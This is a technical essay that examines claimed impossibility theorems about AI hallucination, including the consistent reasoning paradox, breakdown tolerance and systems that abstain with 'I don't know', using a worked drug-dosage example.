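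In the diagonal theorem, each model has an input on which its most likely reply is wrong and every other reply is right. If the only replies are yes and no, the most likely one has a probability of at least one half, so the model errs at least half the time on that input. With free text, the guaranteed error rate is only one divided by the number of possible outputs, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴¹ for outputs of 100 letters. If the set of outputs is infinite, the proof gives no positive lower bound on the error rate.

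The limit from information is supposed to follow from a model's finite capacity. Shi and colleagues take a truth, replace its answer to one question with a long random string, and assert that the model must give this string a negligible probability because it has no information about it. Again, they choose the truth after the model is fixed. A simpler argument would prove their lemma. At most 100 strings can each have a probability of 1 per cent or more, so the model prints any other string less than 1 per cent of the time. This holds for a model of any size, so it doesn't depend on capacity.

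Shi and colleagues then claim an "absolute escape" from these limits through an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions, even ones no algorithm can answer. Their theorem describes a truth on which every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with an oracle does not. The claim about ordinary models, as written, contrasts the oracle with only one model at a time. Listing all models and assigning each a separate question would repair this. The claim about the model with an oracle is true by definition, because they define the truth as whatever the oracle answers and have the model copy those answers.

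They assert without proof that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it replies, is such an oracle. But a document store is a finite file, and a model that searches it is still an ordinary algorithm. In their own experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters using retrieval correctly answered about 98.6 per cent of questions about invented scientific facts, and it scored 76.5 per cent on a robustness test with 15 per cent noise in the data. With the theorem's oracle, it would have scored 100 per cent on both.

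Shi and colleagues also recommend that a system state its limits when a question is too hard for it. But that reply is the worst possible error under their own measure for the halting problem, because it gives the correct answer zero probability.

### Gödel and the stages of a language model

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) makes the most sweeping claim, that errors are unavoidable at every stage of a language model: compiling training data, retrieving facts, understanding the request, generating text and checking the result.

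Their argument about training data borrows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of axioms with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They have a model print the sentence "there exist true facts beyond the facts in my training database". If the sentence is false, the model has printed a falsehood. If it is true, they still count it as a hallucination, merely because nothing in the database verifies it. Gödel's theorem is about proofs from axioms, and it does not apply here because they never define what it takes for one fact to verify another. It is obvious anyway that no finite database contains every truth, since there are infinitely many true sums, but a calculator gets sums right without storing them.

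For retrieval, Banerjee and colleagues ask whether a given Turing machine accepts one particular string and no others. They claim that an algorithm for this question would also determine whether any machine *M* accepts any string *x*, which is known to be undecidable. This step fails as written, because *M* might accept other strings as well as *x*, and the algorithm would then answer no. Altering *M* so that it rejects every string except *x* fixes this, and they use that technique later in the paper. The fixed proof shows that the question is undecidable, but the question is about predicting what arbitrary machines will do, whereas a program can find a fact in a finite database by checking the entries one by one. Their argument about understanding requests reuses the reduction and has the same gap.

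They correctly conclude that no algorithm can always predict whether a language model will stop generating text, because earlier work showed that such a model can simulate any Turing machine. They then say that the model "can generate anything at all", hallucinations included, but this doesn't follow. For example, suppose a program simulates another program and prints "yes" after each step. No algorithm can determine in general whether it will stop, yet it never prints anything but "yes".

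The claim about fact-checking is false under its own assumptions. Banerjee and colleagues compare a model with an ideal one, which they assume is a Turing machine that the checker can use. The checker could then correct every error in one step by printing the ideal model's answer.

Their claim that oracles also have limits is better supported. An oracle for the halting problem can determine whether any ordinary program halts, but no program using that oracle can decide halting for all programs that use it. The escape that Shi and colleagues describe therefore works for the truth they chose but fails for others.

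Banerjee and colleagues illustrate their case with a request that has no finite answer. It asks a chatbot to write a five-word sentence, then keep adding text in front of it to announce how many words remain. They report that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed. But a chatbot could have replied that nobody can complete the task. Bowen Xu makes this point about both papers. Some problems have no solution, or none that a model can compute with its resources, but a model that says so is not wrong.

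## How large a tolerance would be enough

A wrong yes or no is simply wrong, whereas a numerical answer can be close to right. If a system has to give a plan or a quantity, a generous tolerance might let it answer every input acceptably. How generous it must be depends on the problem, and the *breakdown tolerance* measures this. Bastounis and colleagues, who call it the strong breakdown epsilon, define it for a problem with inputs Ω and solution map Ξ as

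sup{ε ≥ 0 : for every Turing machine Γ there is an input ι in Ω with dist(Γ(ι), Ξ(ι)) > ε}.

The breakdown tolerance is the supremum, or upper end, of the set of all ε for which every algorithm is off by more than ε on at least one input. Every algorithm fails on at least one input if the tolerance is smaller than this, while at least one algorithm succeeds on every input if it is larger. For adding two described numbers, the breakdown tolerance is 0, since a program can get as close to the sum as anyone asks.

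### The dosage problem

In the dosage problem with one rate of exactly 0.5 and the other at most slightly higher, the breakdown tolerance is exactly 1 if the inputs include a tie at 0.5 and a system receives the rates as descriptions.

A tolerance of 1 is enough because a program can always print (1, 1), which is correct at the tie and has an error of 1 on every other input.

No tolerance below 1 is enough. Given any solver, we can write two descriptions that return 0.5 for every request while they simulate the solver on these same two descriptions. If the solver never prints a plan, it has failed. If it does, the descriptions check which treatment received more time and raise the rate of the other one, by an amount too small to contradict the values already returned. (Program *C* used the same method with 1 and 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.) Suppose the solver gave the first treatment at least as much time as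 the second. The correct plan is now (0, *c*), with *c* just below 2. Either the solver's first duration is at least *c*/2 when it should be 0, or its second duration is less than *c*/2 when it should be *c*. The error is at least *c*/2 in both cases. The smaller the increase in the rate, the closer *c*/2 is to 1, so no solver can guarantee an error of at most 0.99, or any other number below 1.

The breakdown tolerance is larger for slower treatments. If one rate is exactly 0.1 and the other is the same or slightly higher, the correct plans lie near (10, 0) and (0, 10), the best fixed answer is (5, 5), and the breakdown tolerance is 5. In general, it is 1/(2*r*) when both rates are near *r*. Any proposed tolerance is therefore too small for a dosage problem with slow enough treatments. With rates near 5, the breakdown tolerance is only 0.1, so the tolerance in the main theorem would be just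 enough. The number depends on the unit of time, but it is always half of the treatment time.

The tolerance needed is half the distance between the plans (2, 0) and (0, 2), because the correct plan jumps from one to the other as the rates pass through the tie, and a single output can do no better than the midpoint. When an answer varies smoothly with the input, as 1/*a* does with *a*, a solver can halve its error by determining the input about twice as accurately. Near the tie, more accurate rates don't reduce the error this way because the two candidate plans stay just as far apart.

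### Impossible, slow and easy

A leap alone does not make a problem unsolvable. If the two rates always differ by at least 0.001, approximations to within 2⁻¹² show which treatment is faster, so the solver needs only a fixed amount of work. If the rates can be arbitrarily close but never equal, a solver can refine its approximations until the rates separate, and the breakdown tolerance falls to 0. But this can take arbitrarily long, because no precision set in advance is enough for every pair of rates.

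In *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić introduced the breakdown tolerance and found all three kinds of difficulty in a single set of inputs. The original problem is the ninth on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of problems for the twenty-first century. It asks for a polynomial-time algorithm over the real numbers that decides whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution and, if so, finds one. In the extended version, the algorithm can obtain only approximations of the numbers in the problem.

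Their theorem covers linear programming, of which the dosage problem is a tiny case. It also covers basis pursuit and lasso, two methods for recovering a signal or selecting variables from data. An output has *K* correct digits if its error is at most 10⁻ᴷ. For each of these problems and every whole number *K* above 2, there is a set of inputs for which all of the following hold:

- No algorithm produces *K* correct digits on every input.
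- Some algorithm produces *K* − 1 correct digits on every input. But for any algorithm and any time limit, there is an input on which it either exceeds the limit or misses that accuracy.
- Some algorithm produces *K* − 2 correct digits on every input in polynomial time.

Random choices help very little with *K* digits. No randomised algorithm that always halts can succeed on every input with a probability above 1/2. If the algorithm may sometimes run forever, the limit rises to 2/3, and one algorithm reaches it. The first two statements hold even for inputs of a fixed size, with as few as four equations and five unknowns, so the obstacle doesn't come from the size of the problem.

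Putting two dosage problems into each input and asking for all four durations gives a similar split. In problem A, one rate is exactly 100 and the other is the same or slightly higher. In problem B, one rate is exactly 10 and the other is always slightly higher, so ties never occur. The midway plans are off by at most 0.005 in A and 0.05 in B.

| Tolerance | Problem A | Problem B | Both together |
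|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (three digits) | Impossible | Possible, with no time limit | Impossible |
| 0.01 (two digits) | The midway plan is good enough | Possible, with no time limit | Possible, with no time limit |
| 0.1 (one digit) | The midway plan is good enough | The midway plan is good enough | Easy |

Requiring one fewer digit of accuracy can make an impossible task possible, and requiring two fewer can make it trivial. Bastounis and colleagues use a more elaborate construction, in which the number of variables can grow.

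The 2021 and 2024 theorems give the algorithm different access to its input. In the 2021 theorem, the algorithm can request each number to within 2⁻ᵏ, for any *k*, but it can't see where the replies come from, and it must succeed whatever replies it receives within that margin. In the 2024 theorem, it receives descriptions whose text it can read. The 2021 impossibility result is therefore partly about missing information, and it applies to any procedure that reads finitely many approximations before it answers, including an imaginary machine that can decide the halting problem. The 2024 result is about what Turing machines can compute, so that imaginary machine would escape it in the dosage problem by working out from the two programs whether the rates are equal.

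Numerical analysts usually look for this kind of trouble with condition numbers, which compare a small change in the input with the resulting change in the answer. A large one is a warning, but the 2021 theorem holds even for inputs with modest condition numbers. The condition number of the solution map, for example, is at most 179, and in the dosage problem it is only 4. It is calculated from the shortest distance between the correct answers for one input and those for a neighbouring input. Since (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both correct at the tie, the correct plan on either side is close to one of them, so the condition number doesn't reflect the jump between the two plans.

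### Solvers near a tie

Bastounis and colleagues also tested commercial software in 2021. They gave linprog, the linear programming solver in Matlab, what amounts to a dosage problem with rates 1 and 1 − δ, for which the correct plan is (1, 0). All three of its methods were accurate for δ = 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006). At δ = 2⁻²⁶, two of them had an error of 1.4, the straight-line distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so they had apparently returned the plan that uses only the slower treatment. By δ = 2⁻³⁰, the third method's error had grown to 0.71, the distance from (1, 0) to the midway plan (½, ½), but linprog reported success in this test and all the others.

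These failures do not follow from the theorem. Matlab works to a relative precision of about 2⁻⁵², so a short program that compared the two rates would have given the correct answer. The failures came from a general-purpose solver at its default settings. Their test of Matlab's lasso command, on data with two nearly identical columns, is closer to the theorem's middle case. At δ = 2⁻⁷, a stricter accuracy setting removed an error of 0.68, and the command took a fiftieth of a second. At 2⁻¹⁵, the command also needed a far higher step limit and took 23 minutes. At 2⁻²⁰, it had printed nothing after 12 hours.

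Near ties can be common. In another experiment, Bastounis and colleagues drew the coefficients of a single equation at random and counted how often standard solvers got two digits right. Basis pursuit with one equation and *N* unknowns is like a dosage problem with *N* treatments, and the more treatments there are, the closer the two fastest tend to be. For coefficients drawn uniformly from an interval, they state that the success rate of one solver tends to 0 as *N* grows, but they leave the proof to later work. In the lasso version with normally distributed coefficients, success eventually becomes almost certain, because the correct answers shrink towards 0 and even a program that always prints zeros falls within the tolerance.

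### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

The same techniques contributed to work on Smale's eighteenth problem, which concerns the limits of artificial intelligence. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen published a result on it in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022). In their setting, the algorithm should output a neural network that reconstructs an image from measurements, as a medical scanner does. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) summarises their analysis. Earlier mathematics shows that networks with excellent accuracy exist, but in a general setting no algorithm can train or otherwise compute one. Under certain conditions an algorithm can, and the resulting network is both accurate and stable. These conditions cover useful tasks such as Fourier imaging from sparse data, which builds an image from only some of the usual measurements.

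A network can exist even when no algorithm can find it. In the dosage problem, likewise, every pair of rates has a correct plan that a one-line program can print, but no algorithm can pick a suitable one-line program for every pair of descriptions. A theorem that some network approximates a given function well therefore does not guarantee that training will produce that network, however much computing power it uses.

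### A nearly best plan, or a plan near the best one

All these limits concern the distance between the output and a correct answer. In an optimisation problem we can also measure how good the output is, and by that measure the dosage problem is easy. The shortest possible treatment time is 1/*a*, where *a* is the larger of the two rates. A program can approximate the larger rate without knowing which treatment it belongs to, because the larger of two approximations is close to the larger of the two numbers. The breakdown tolerance for the shortest time is therefore 0.

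A program can also find a plan that takes nearly the shortest time:

1. Obtain both rates to within 2⁻¹⁰.
2. Choose the treatment with the larger approximation, or the first treatment if the two are equal.
3. Divide 1 by that approximation, and run the chosen treatment for that many seconds.

The plan takes within 0.004 seconds of the shortest time, and the dose is within 0.2 per cent of 1. More accurate approximations can make both errors as small as required. The program may choose the slower treatment, but only when the two take almost the same time. For the rates 0.5 and 0.501, the plan (2, 0) takes only 0.2 per cent longer than the quickest plan, yet its error is 2, twice the breakdown tolerance. If the task were to find a plan that takes close to the shortest time, with the same small allowance for the dose, an always-answering system could succeed on every input of this problem. The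 proof that it must hallucinate depends on asking for a plan whose numbers are close to those of the best plan.

The problem becomes hard again if we ask a third question, "Can the dose be delivered in less than 2 seconds?" The answer is yes for every pair of rates except the tie. No algorithm can always answer correctly from descriptions, even though the shortest time itself can be computed to any precision. Bastounis and colleagues proved a related result for linear programs in general. With approximate data, no algorithm can always decide whether some solution gives a value of the quantity being minimised that, when cut off after *K* decimal places, is at or below a given limit.

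Yet mathematicians have relied on answers to questions of this type. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured how to pack equal spheres as densely as possible, and the computer-assisted proof led by Thomas Hales required more than 50,000 such decisions about linear programs with approximate data. Each time there was a solution strictly below the limit, so the computer could decide quickly. A computer can therefore answer every question of this type that a proof needs, even though no algorithm can answer all of them.

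### When closeness to the best answer matters

Bastounis and colleagues noted in 2021 that a rich literature already deals with the minimum value, and that a nearly minimal value does not guarantee closeness to a minimiser, a point where the function reaches its minimum. They study minimisers because people want the minimiser in estimation, learning and signal recovery, a reason they call "self-evident". This is convincing for a medical scan, where the minimiser is the picture and the minimum value is a number that doctors don't look at. It also makes sense for lasso when a researcher wants to know which of two similar factors explains an outcome, because two sets of coefficients may fit the data almost equally well and point to different factors.

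The case for the stricter demand, closeness to the minimiser, is weaker when the inputs are measurements. If an instrument measures the rates as 0.5 and 0.501 with an error of 1 per cent, the true order may be the reverse. The best plan for the measured rates is then no more trustworthy than the other one, and a solver loses nothing of value by missing it. Near a tie, closeness to the minimiser matters mainly when the numbers are exact by definition, or when the question is which option is better, however small the difference.

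For signal recovery, Bastounis and colleagues show that their limit often does no harm. Basis pursuit looks for the signal whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, among those that fit the measurements to within a margin δ. They assume that the true signal has few non-zero entries and that the measurements satisfy the robust nullspace property, a standard condition that keeps such signals distinguishable. The breakdown tolerance is then at least δ/2 and at most a constant times δ. With δ = 0.01, for example, no algorithm can guarantee three correct digits of the minimiser. But the minimiser is only an estimate of the true signal, and the usual guarantees for its accuracy also allow an error proportional to δ, so computing it much more precisely would not give a better estimate of the signal.

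However, the constant exceeds 240 under the conditions of the theorem, so the proven algorithm may be off by more than 240 times δ. The impossibility proof rules out only errors below δ/2.

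## Correct on one wording of each problem, wrong on others

With a tolerance of 0.1, no algorithm solves the dosage problem for every pair of descriptions if the inputs include the tie. Bastounis and colleagues pair this impossibility with a positive result, and they call the contrast the *consistent reasoning paradox*. A *wording* of a dosage problem here means a pair of descriptions, one for each rate, and two wordings are equivalent if they describe the same two rates. In these terms, the first two parts of their theorem are:

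- **Part I.** Choose exactly one wording of each problem, in any way you like. Some algorithm gives an acceptable answer to every chosen wording. On every other wording, it either gives an acceptable answer or runs forever.
- **Part II.** Every algorithm fails on infinitely many wordings. If it always gives a plausible answer, it hallucinates on infinitely many.

Both parts concern the same patients and the same rates. Only the range of wordings differs.

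### The algorithm with one stored answer

The dosage problem has a single tie, in which both rates are 0.5, so the chosen wordings include exactly one wording of the tie. The algorithm for part I has the text of that wording stored, and it treats every other input as if the rates differed:

1. Compare the input with the stored text. If they are identical, print (1, 1) and stop.
2. Otherwise, start with *n* = 1.
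3. Obtain both rates to within 2⁻ⁿ and subtract the second approximation from the first.
4. If the result is greater than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, print (2, 0) and stop. If it is less than −2 × 2⁻ⁿ, print (0, 2) and stop.
5. Otherwise, increase *n* by 1 and go back to step 3.

If the two approximations differ by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, that proves which treatment is faster, so the printed plan is within 0.04 of the correct one. If the true rates differ, the algorithm stops by the time 4 × 2⁻ⁿ is smaller than the gap between them. For rates of 0.5 and 0.51, it stops by *n* = 9, and for two rates 2⁻⁵⁰ apart, by *n* = 53.

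On any other wording of the tie, the algorithm never stops, so it fails without giving a wrong answer. Suppose the stored wording consists of two programs that return 0.5 for every *n*, and someone replaces the second with a program that returns 0.4 followed by *n* nines. The two approximations then always differ, but by far less than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, so the algorithm refines them forever. Adding a blank line to one of the stored programs also makes the algorithm run forever.

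Steps 2 to 5 follow a lemma that Bastounis and colleagues prove just before the theorem. In their version of the problem, the dose is 0.2 and the faster rate is always 0.5, so the correct plan is (0.4, 0) or (0, 0.4), except at the tie. They show that the refining algorithm runs forever on every wording of the tie and answers every other wording acceptably. Adding the stored text is enough to prove part I.

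Oddly, the refining algorithm is silent only at the tie, where an answer is easiest to get right.

Each choice of wordings needs its own algorithm, and finding the right one means knowing which of the chosen wordings describes the tie. Another part of the theorem shows that mathematicians may be unable to prove this. Bastounis and colleagues show that for some choice of wordings, an algorithm answers all of them correctly, but one of its answers has no proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. (They assume that ZFC never proves that a program halts when it actually runs forever.)

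We can build such a wording by changing the self-referring descriptions that make a solver fail. Instead of simulating a solver, the two descriptions search through all ZFC proofs for one that shows some plan to be acceptable for these same descriptions. They return 0.5 unless they find one. If they do, they slightly raise the rate of whichever treatment the plan gives less time, which makes the plan wrong. ZFC would then prove both that the plan is acceptable and that it isn't. Under the assumption this cannot happen, so the search never ends and the descriptions describe the tie. The plan (1, 1) is therefore correct, but ZFC cannot prove it. An algorithm that has this wording stored still prints the right answer.

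Part I also depends on there being only one tie. If the problem included every pair of fractions from 0.5 to 0.51, there would be infinitely many ties. We could then assign each algorithm its own tie, at some rate below 0.51, and write self-referring descriptions that make it fail at or very near that tie. Because different algorithms would fail on different problems, we could choose just one wording of each problem and still have no algorithm that answers all the chosen wordings correctly. Bastounis and colleagues let both rates vary in the non-technical part of their paper, but their formal theorem avoids this difficulty by fixing the faster rate.

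### What counts as consistent reasoning

Bastounis and colleagues say that a system *reasons consistently* if it always halts and, whenever it is κ-correct on one wording, it is κ-correct on every equivalent wording. (A system that can abstain may also say "I don't know" to the equivalent wordings.) If an always-answering system reasoned consistently and was κ-correct on one wording of each problem, it would be κ-correct on every wording. Part II shows that this is impossible, so an always-answering system that is κ-correct on one wording of each problem cannot reason consistently.

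Reasoning consistently is easy if it is the only requirement. A program that prints (50, 50) for every patient reasons consistently because it is never correct, so the condition never applies. A program that always prints (2, 0) also reasons consistently, because whether that plan is right for a patient doesn't depend on the wording. The impossibility therefore depends on the second requirement, a correct answer to at least one wording of each problem.

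The definition allows a system to answer equivalent wordings differently. The system may answer (2, 0) to one wording of the tie and (0, 2) to another, since both are correct. It may also give a different wrong answer to each wording of a problem.

The refining algorithm on its own breaks only the rule that a consistent system must halt. Adding the stored answer makes it correct on one wording of the tie, but it still fails on the rest, so it now breaks the other consistency rule too.

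### Answering without recognising the wording

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paradox does more than repeat the fact that no algorithm can always tell whether two descriptions describe the same number. They point out that a system can answer some questions without identifying the numbers in them, as in their polar bear puzzle, which involves multiplication by zero.

The dosage problem lies between that puzzle and full recognition in difficulty. To recognise a wording, a system must tell whether the first treatment is faster, the second is faster or the two are equal. To answer the problem, it only has to avoid choosing the slower treatment, so it can choose either if the two are equal. A system that could match every wording to its rates could solve the dosage problem by comparing two fractions, so recognition is at least as hard as answering.

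Bastounis and colleagues show that it is strictly harder, because even a correct plan doesn't make recognition possible. In their version, (0.4, 0) is correct at the tie and also whenever the first treatment is faster, by any margin, so it does not reveal the rates. Suppose that an algorithm *R* could nevertheless identify the rates of every wording if it received a correct plan as a hint, and that it gave some reply even if the hint was wrong. We could then do without the hint:

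1. Run *R* on the wording twice, once with the hint (0.4, 0) and once with (0, 0.4). At least one of these plans is correct.
2. If the two replies agree, accept them, since at least one came from a correct hint.
3. If they disagree, the rates must differ, because at the tie both hints are correct and both replies would be right. Run the refining algorithm, which now has to stop, to find out which hint was correct, and accept the reply that goes with it.

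This procedure would identify every wording without help, and would therefore determine whether the two described rates are equal. No algorithm can do that, so *R* cannot exist.

Bastounis and colleagues add that their problems are strictly easier than the halting problem. One therefore cannot prove part II in the usual way, by showing that an algorithm that solved them would also solve the halting problem. They call the paradox "a completely different phenomenon" from the errors that follow from the halting problem.

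The contrast between one wording and many is not unique to the dosage problem, since the halting problem shows it too. Group programs by the step at which they halt, with all the programs that never halt in one group, and choose one program from each group. An algorithm can store the text of the chosen program that never halts, answer "runs forever" when given that program, and run any other chosen program until it stops. This decides halting correctly for every chosen program, although no algorithm can do so for all programs. As in the dosage problem, all the inputs that cause trouble belong to one group, so choosing one input per group leaves only one of them to store. The dosage problem differs in that answering remains impossible even with a tolerance, and even though either treatment is acceptable at the tie.

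### From the Turing test to human fallibility

Bastounis and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that human-like intelligence in a machine brings human-like fallibility. Their argument uses the imitation game, now called the Turing test, which Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing assumed that the computer's best strategy was to answer as a person naturally would.

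Bastounis and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence, an AI at least equal to people, would pass this test. People reason consistently about simple arithmetic. If they are told that Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm, they say Lisa is taller however the question is worded. The interrogator could also instruct both players to reason consistently. The person would obey, because their role is to help the interrogator, so the computer would have to obey too. If the computer also always answered, it would hallucinate on infinitely many inputs.

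The Lisa and John example shows only that people are consistent when they can easily see that two wordings are equivalent. If the interrogator sent two long programs that both seemed to describe 0.5, a mathematician might fail to work out the rates and would say so. Bastounis and colleagues agree that people cope with the paradox by saying "I don't know". A computer that imitated people would therefore sometimes say it too, so the Turing test gives no reason to build one that always answers.

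Part II applies to every algorithm, so fallibility does not come from being like a human. For example, the program that always prints (2, 0) does not imitate humans, yet it hallucinates on infinitely many wordings. The wish for human-like intelligence matters only as a reason to require a system to accept every wording.

Having infinitely many wordings doesn't by itself cause the errors either. The rate 0.5 equals 1/2, 2/4, 3/6 and so on, and a program that cancels common factors handles all of these fractions correctly. More generally, suppose that one program could list all the allowed wordings with their rates. A system could then search the list until it found its input, read off the rates and compare them. It would always answer, always be right and reason consistently. No program can produce such a list when the descriptions can be arbitrary programs, because no program can list all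 the descriptions of 0.5. The paper's opening example, "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?", looks much more like 1/2 and 2/4 than like two arbitrary programs.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper on how to score language models, Ravikumar (2026) misses this distinction when he describes the equivalent inputs in the theorem as a computably enumerable family of paraphrases. If one program could list these families for all the problems, the search would succeed and the impossibility would disappear. He is more careful about existing language models, and does not apply the theorem to them directly because he does not claim that they reason consistently in the formal sense.

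Still, ordinary language can express harder wordings than these paraphrases. For example, someone could say: "Both rates are 0.5, unless some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. In that case, let 2*k* be the smallest such number, and raise the first rate by 2⁻ᵏ if *k* is even, or the second if *k* is odd." A program can compute both rates to any precision, but nobody knows whether such an even number exists. A system that has to reply with a plan may be right, but nobody can currently prove that it is. A system that accepts any question in English has to accept this one, which supports the claim that general systems cannot accept only easy wordings. But this is a single question, and a system could have a correct answer to it stored. The impossibility result requires infinitely many such wordings. Those that Bastounis and colleagues construct to make a given system fail contain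 that system's own code for solving linear programs.

The paradox has been summed up as a failure "even on computable problems". The dosage problem is computable when its rates are written as fractions, and a short program solves it. Allowing arbitrary descriptions of the rates as inputs makes it a different problem, which is not computable. A hospital could avoid the difficulty by accepting rates only as decimals or fractions. Its program could then always answer without ever choosing the slower treatment.

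## What a system gains and loses by saying "I don't know"

The impossibility results for the halting problem and the dosage problem apply to systems that must give a definite answer. A system that may abstain can avoid all errors, at worst by replying "I don't know" to everything, so the question is how much it can still answer. In the dosage problem, if someone keeps allowing it more effort, it can answer every wording except those of the tie. If it has to stop by itself, it must also abstain on some wordings it could have answered.

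### The dosage problem with a budget

The refining algorithm obtains both rates to within 2⁻ⁿ, increasing *n* until the approximations differ by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. It is never wrong, but it runs forever when the rates are equal. We can make it abstain in that case by setting a budget *N* and having it reply "I don't know" if it has found no answer after trying *n* = *N*.

Suppose the rates differ by 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Each approximation may be off by 2⁻ⁿ, so the two may differ by as little as 2⁻¹⁰ − 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. The rule requires them to differ by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. At *n* = 12, the smallest possible difference exactly equals this threshold, which is not enough. At *n* = 13, it is three times the threshold, so a budget of 13 is always enough. A smaller budget may be enough if the errors push the approximations apart. If the rates are equal, the approximations never differ by more than 2 ×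 2⁻ⁿ, so no budget is enough.

The system has to try every precision up to *N*, because an answer available at one precision can be unavailable at a higher one. Suppose the rates are 0.5 + 2⁻²⁰ and 0.5, and that both descriptions return exact values except at *n* = 5, where the first is 2⁻⁵ too high and the second 2⁻⁵ too low. At *n* = 5 the difference is just over 2 × 2⁻⁵, which proves that the first treatment is faster. From *n* = 6 to *n* = 21 the approximations are too close to prove which is faster. A system that checked only precision *N* would answer with a budget of 5 and abstain with a budget of 6.

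Bastounis and colleagues rule out this kind of retraction in their definitions. They call a system *κ-trustworthy* if each of its definite answers is within κ of a correct one. A system with a *giving-up parameter* is a family of systems, one for each budget, that a single program can run. It is trustworthy if, once it gives a definite answer at some budget, it gives an acceptable answer at every larger budget. It may switch from one acceptable answer to another but not go back to "I don't know".

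In the non-technical account, the budget is a number of minutes. A limit on *n* does not limit time, because a description may take very long to return a single fraction. A time limit also works. If we run the refining algorithm for *M* steps and abstain if it has not finished, increasing *M* never makes it retract an answer, because a longer run only continues a shorter one.

The *"I don't know" function* of a trustworthy system shows which inputs the system answers. Its value is 1 for an input if the system gives a definite answer and 0 if it always abstains. If the system has a budget, the value is 1 when it gives a definite answer at some budget and 0 when it abstains at every budget. For the refining algorithm with a budget, the value is 1 when the rates differ and 0 when they are tied.

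A system that must always answer cannot both reason consistently and answer one wording of each problem correctly. A trustworthy system that always halts but may say "I don't know" is automatically consistent in its reasoning, because it never gives a wrong answer and so cannot answer one wording correctly and an equivalent one wrongly. It can still treat equivalent wordings differently. With a budget of 13, for example, it answers the wording with the odd values at *n* = 5 but abstains when both descriptions are exact throughout, even though the rates are the same.

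### Which inputs can a trustworthy system answer?

Suppose we choose in advance the inputs that a system should answer, and call them the *target*. It should abstain on all the others. Bastounis and colleagues prove exactly when a trustworthy system with a given target exists. Without a giving-up parameter, there are two conditions:

- **(a)** Some algorithm decides, for every input of the problem, whether it belongs to the target.
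- **(b)** Some algorithm gives an acceptable answer to every input in the target.

With a giving-up parameter, condition (b) stays the same and condition (a) becomes weaker. Membership in the target only has to belong to the class Σ₁, which means there must be an algorithm *C* that takes an input and a whole number *n* and returns 0 or 1. If the input is in the target, *C* returns 1 from some *n* onwards. Otherwise it always returns 0. A 1 therefore confirms membership, but a 0 never rules it out, because *C* may still return 1 for a larger *n*.

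"This program halts" is in Σ₁, because *C* can run the program for *n* steps. "These two rates differ" is also in Σ₁, because the refining algorithm can confirm a difference. "These two rates are equal" is not in Σ₁. If an algorithm could confirm equality, we could combine it with the refining algorithm to decide whether two described rates are equal, which no algorithm can do.

The proof for systems with a giving-up parameter has two directions. The first assumes that such a system exists and is trustworthy. We can then define *C* to run the system with budget *n* and return 1 if the system gives a definite answer, or 0 if it abstains. For inputs outside the target, *C* always returns 0. For an input in the target, *C* eventually returns 1 as *n* grows, and it continues to do so because a trustworthy system does not retract its answers. The algorithm for condition (b) tries budgets 1, 2,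 3 and so on until the system answers, then prints that answer. For an input in the target, the system must answer at some budget, and the answer is acceptable because the system is trustworthy.

For the other direction, suppose we have *C* and an algorithm *S* that answers every input in the target acceptably. With budget *n*, the new system works as follows:

1. Run *C* on the input with the number *n*.
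2. If *C* returns 0, reply "I don't know".
3. If *C* returns 1, run *S* on the input and print its answer.

On inputs outside the target, *S* might print nonsense or run forever, but the new system never runs *S* on them, so every definite answer it gives is acceptable. The system never retracts an answer, because *C* never goes back from 1 to 0. It answers an input at some budget exactly when that input is in the target.

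The argument is the same without a giving-up parameter, except that a decision algorithm replaces *C*. We get this algorithm from a trustworthy system by running the system once and checking whether it abstains.

The table applies the theorem to four targets in the dosage problem.

| Wordings the system should answer | Condition (a) | Condition (b) | Does a trustworthy system exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
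| None | Decidable | Holds, as there is nothing to answer | Yes |
| All | Decidable | Fails | No |
| Those with unequal rates | In Σ₁ but undecidable | Holds, by the refining algorithm | Only with a giving-up parameter |
| Those of the tie | Not in Σ₁ | Holds, since (1, 1) is always correct | No |

In the second row, the wordings that belong to the target are trivial to identify, but no algorithm can answer them all. The reverse holds in the last row, where a one-line program can answer a tie, but no system can answer every tie while abstaining on all other wordings.

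### Why the budget is necessary

Part V, the last part of the consistent reasoning paradox, concerns the third row and has three statements. First, only one problem in the collection, the tie, has more than one correct answer. Second, at least one trustworthy system with a giving-up parameter answers every wording of the other problems at a large enough budget and abstains on every wording of the tie at every budget. Third, no trustworthy system without a giving-up parameter abstains on exactly the wordings of the tie.

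By the theorem, a system that contradicted the last statement would decide whether two described rates are equal. Bastounis and colleagues add that the difficulty remains even if the system may also answer some wordings of the tie. To see why, suppose that a trustworthy system always halts, has no budget, and answers every wording with unequal rates. It can then abstain only on wordings of the tie, for which (1, 1) is correct. Replacing each "I don't know" with (1, 1) would give a system that always answers and is never wrong, which part II rules out. So a trustworthy system that always halts and has no budget must abstain on some wordings with unequal rates, and in fact on infinitely many, because a stored table could supply any finite number of missing answers.

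The giving-up parameter moves the waiting from the system to the user. A tie is no easier to recognise, so the user can keep raising the budget at a tie and never get an answer. But each abstention does tell the user how far apart the rates can be. If the system abstains with a budget of 13, they differ by at most 4 × 2⁻¹³, or about 0.0005. Choosing the slower treatment would then add at most about 0.002 seconds, so a doctor who cares only about the treatment time can stop there and use either one.

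According to Part V, Bastounis and colleagues' system can also explain every definite answer it gives. They count a solution as explained if the standard axioms, ZFC, prove it correct. In the dosage problem, the explanation is a pair of approximations that differ by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. If both programs are legitimate descriptions, that difference proves which treatment is faster.

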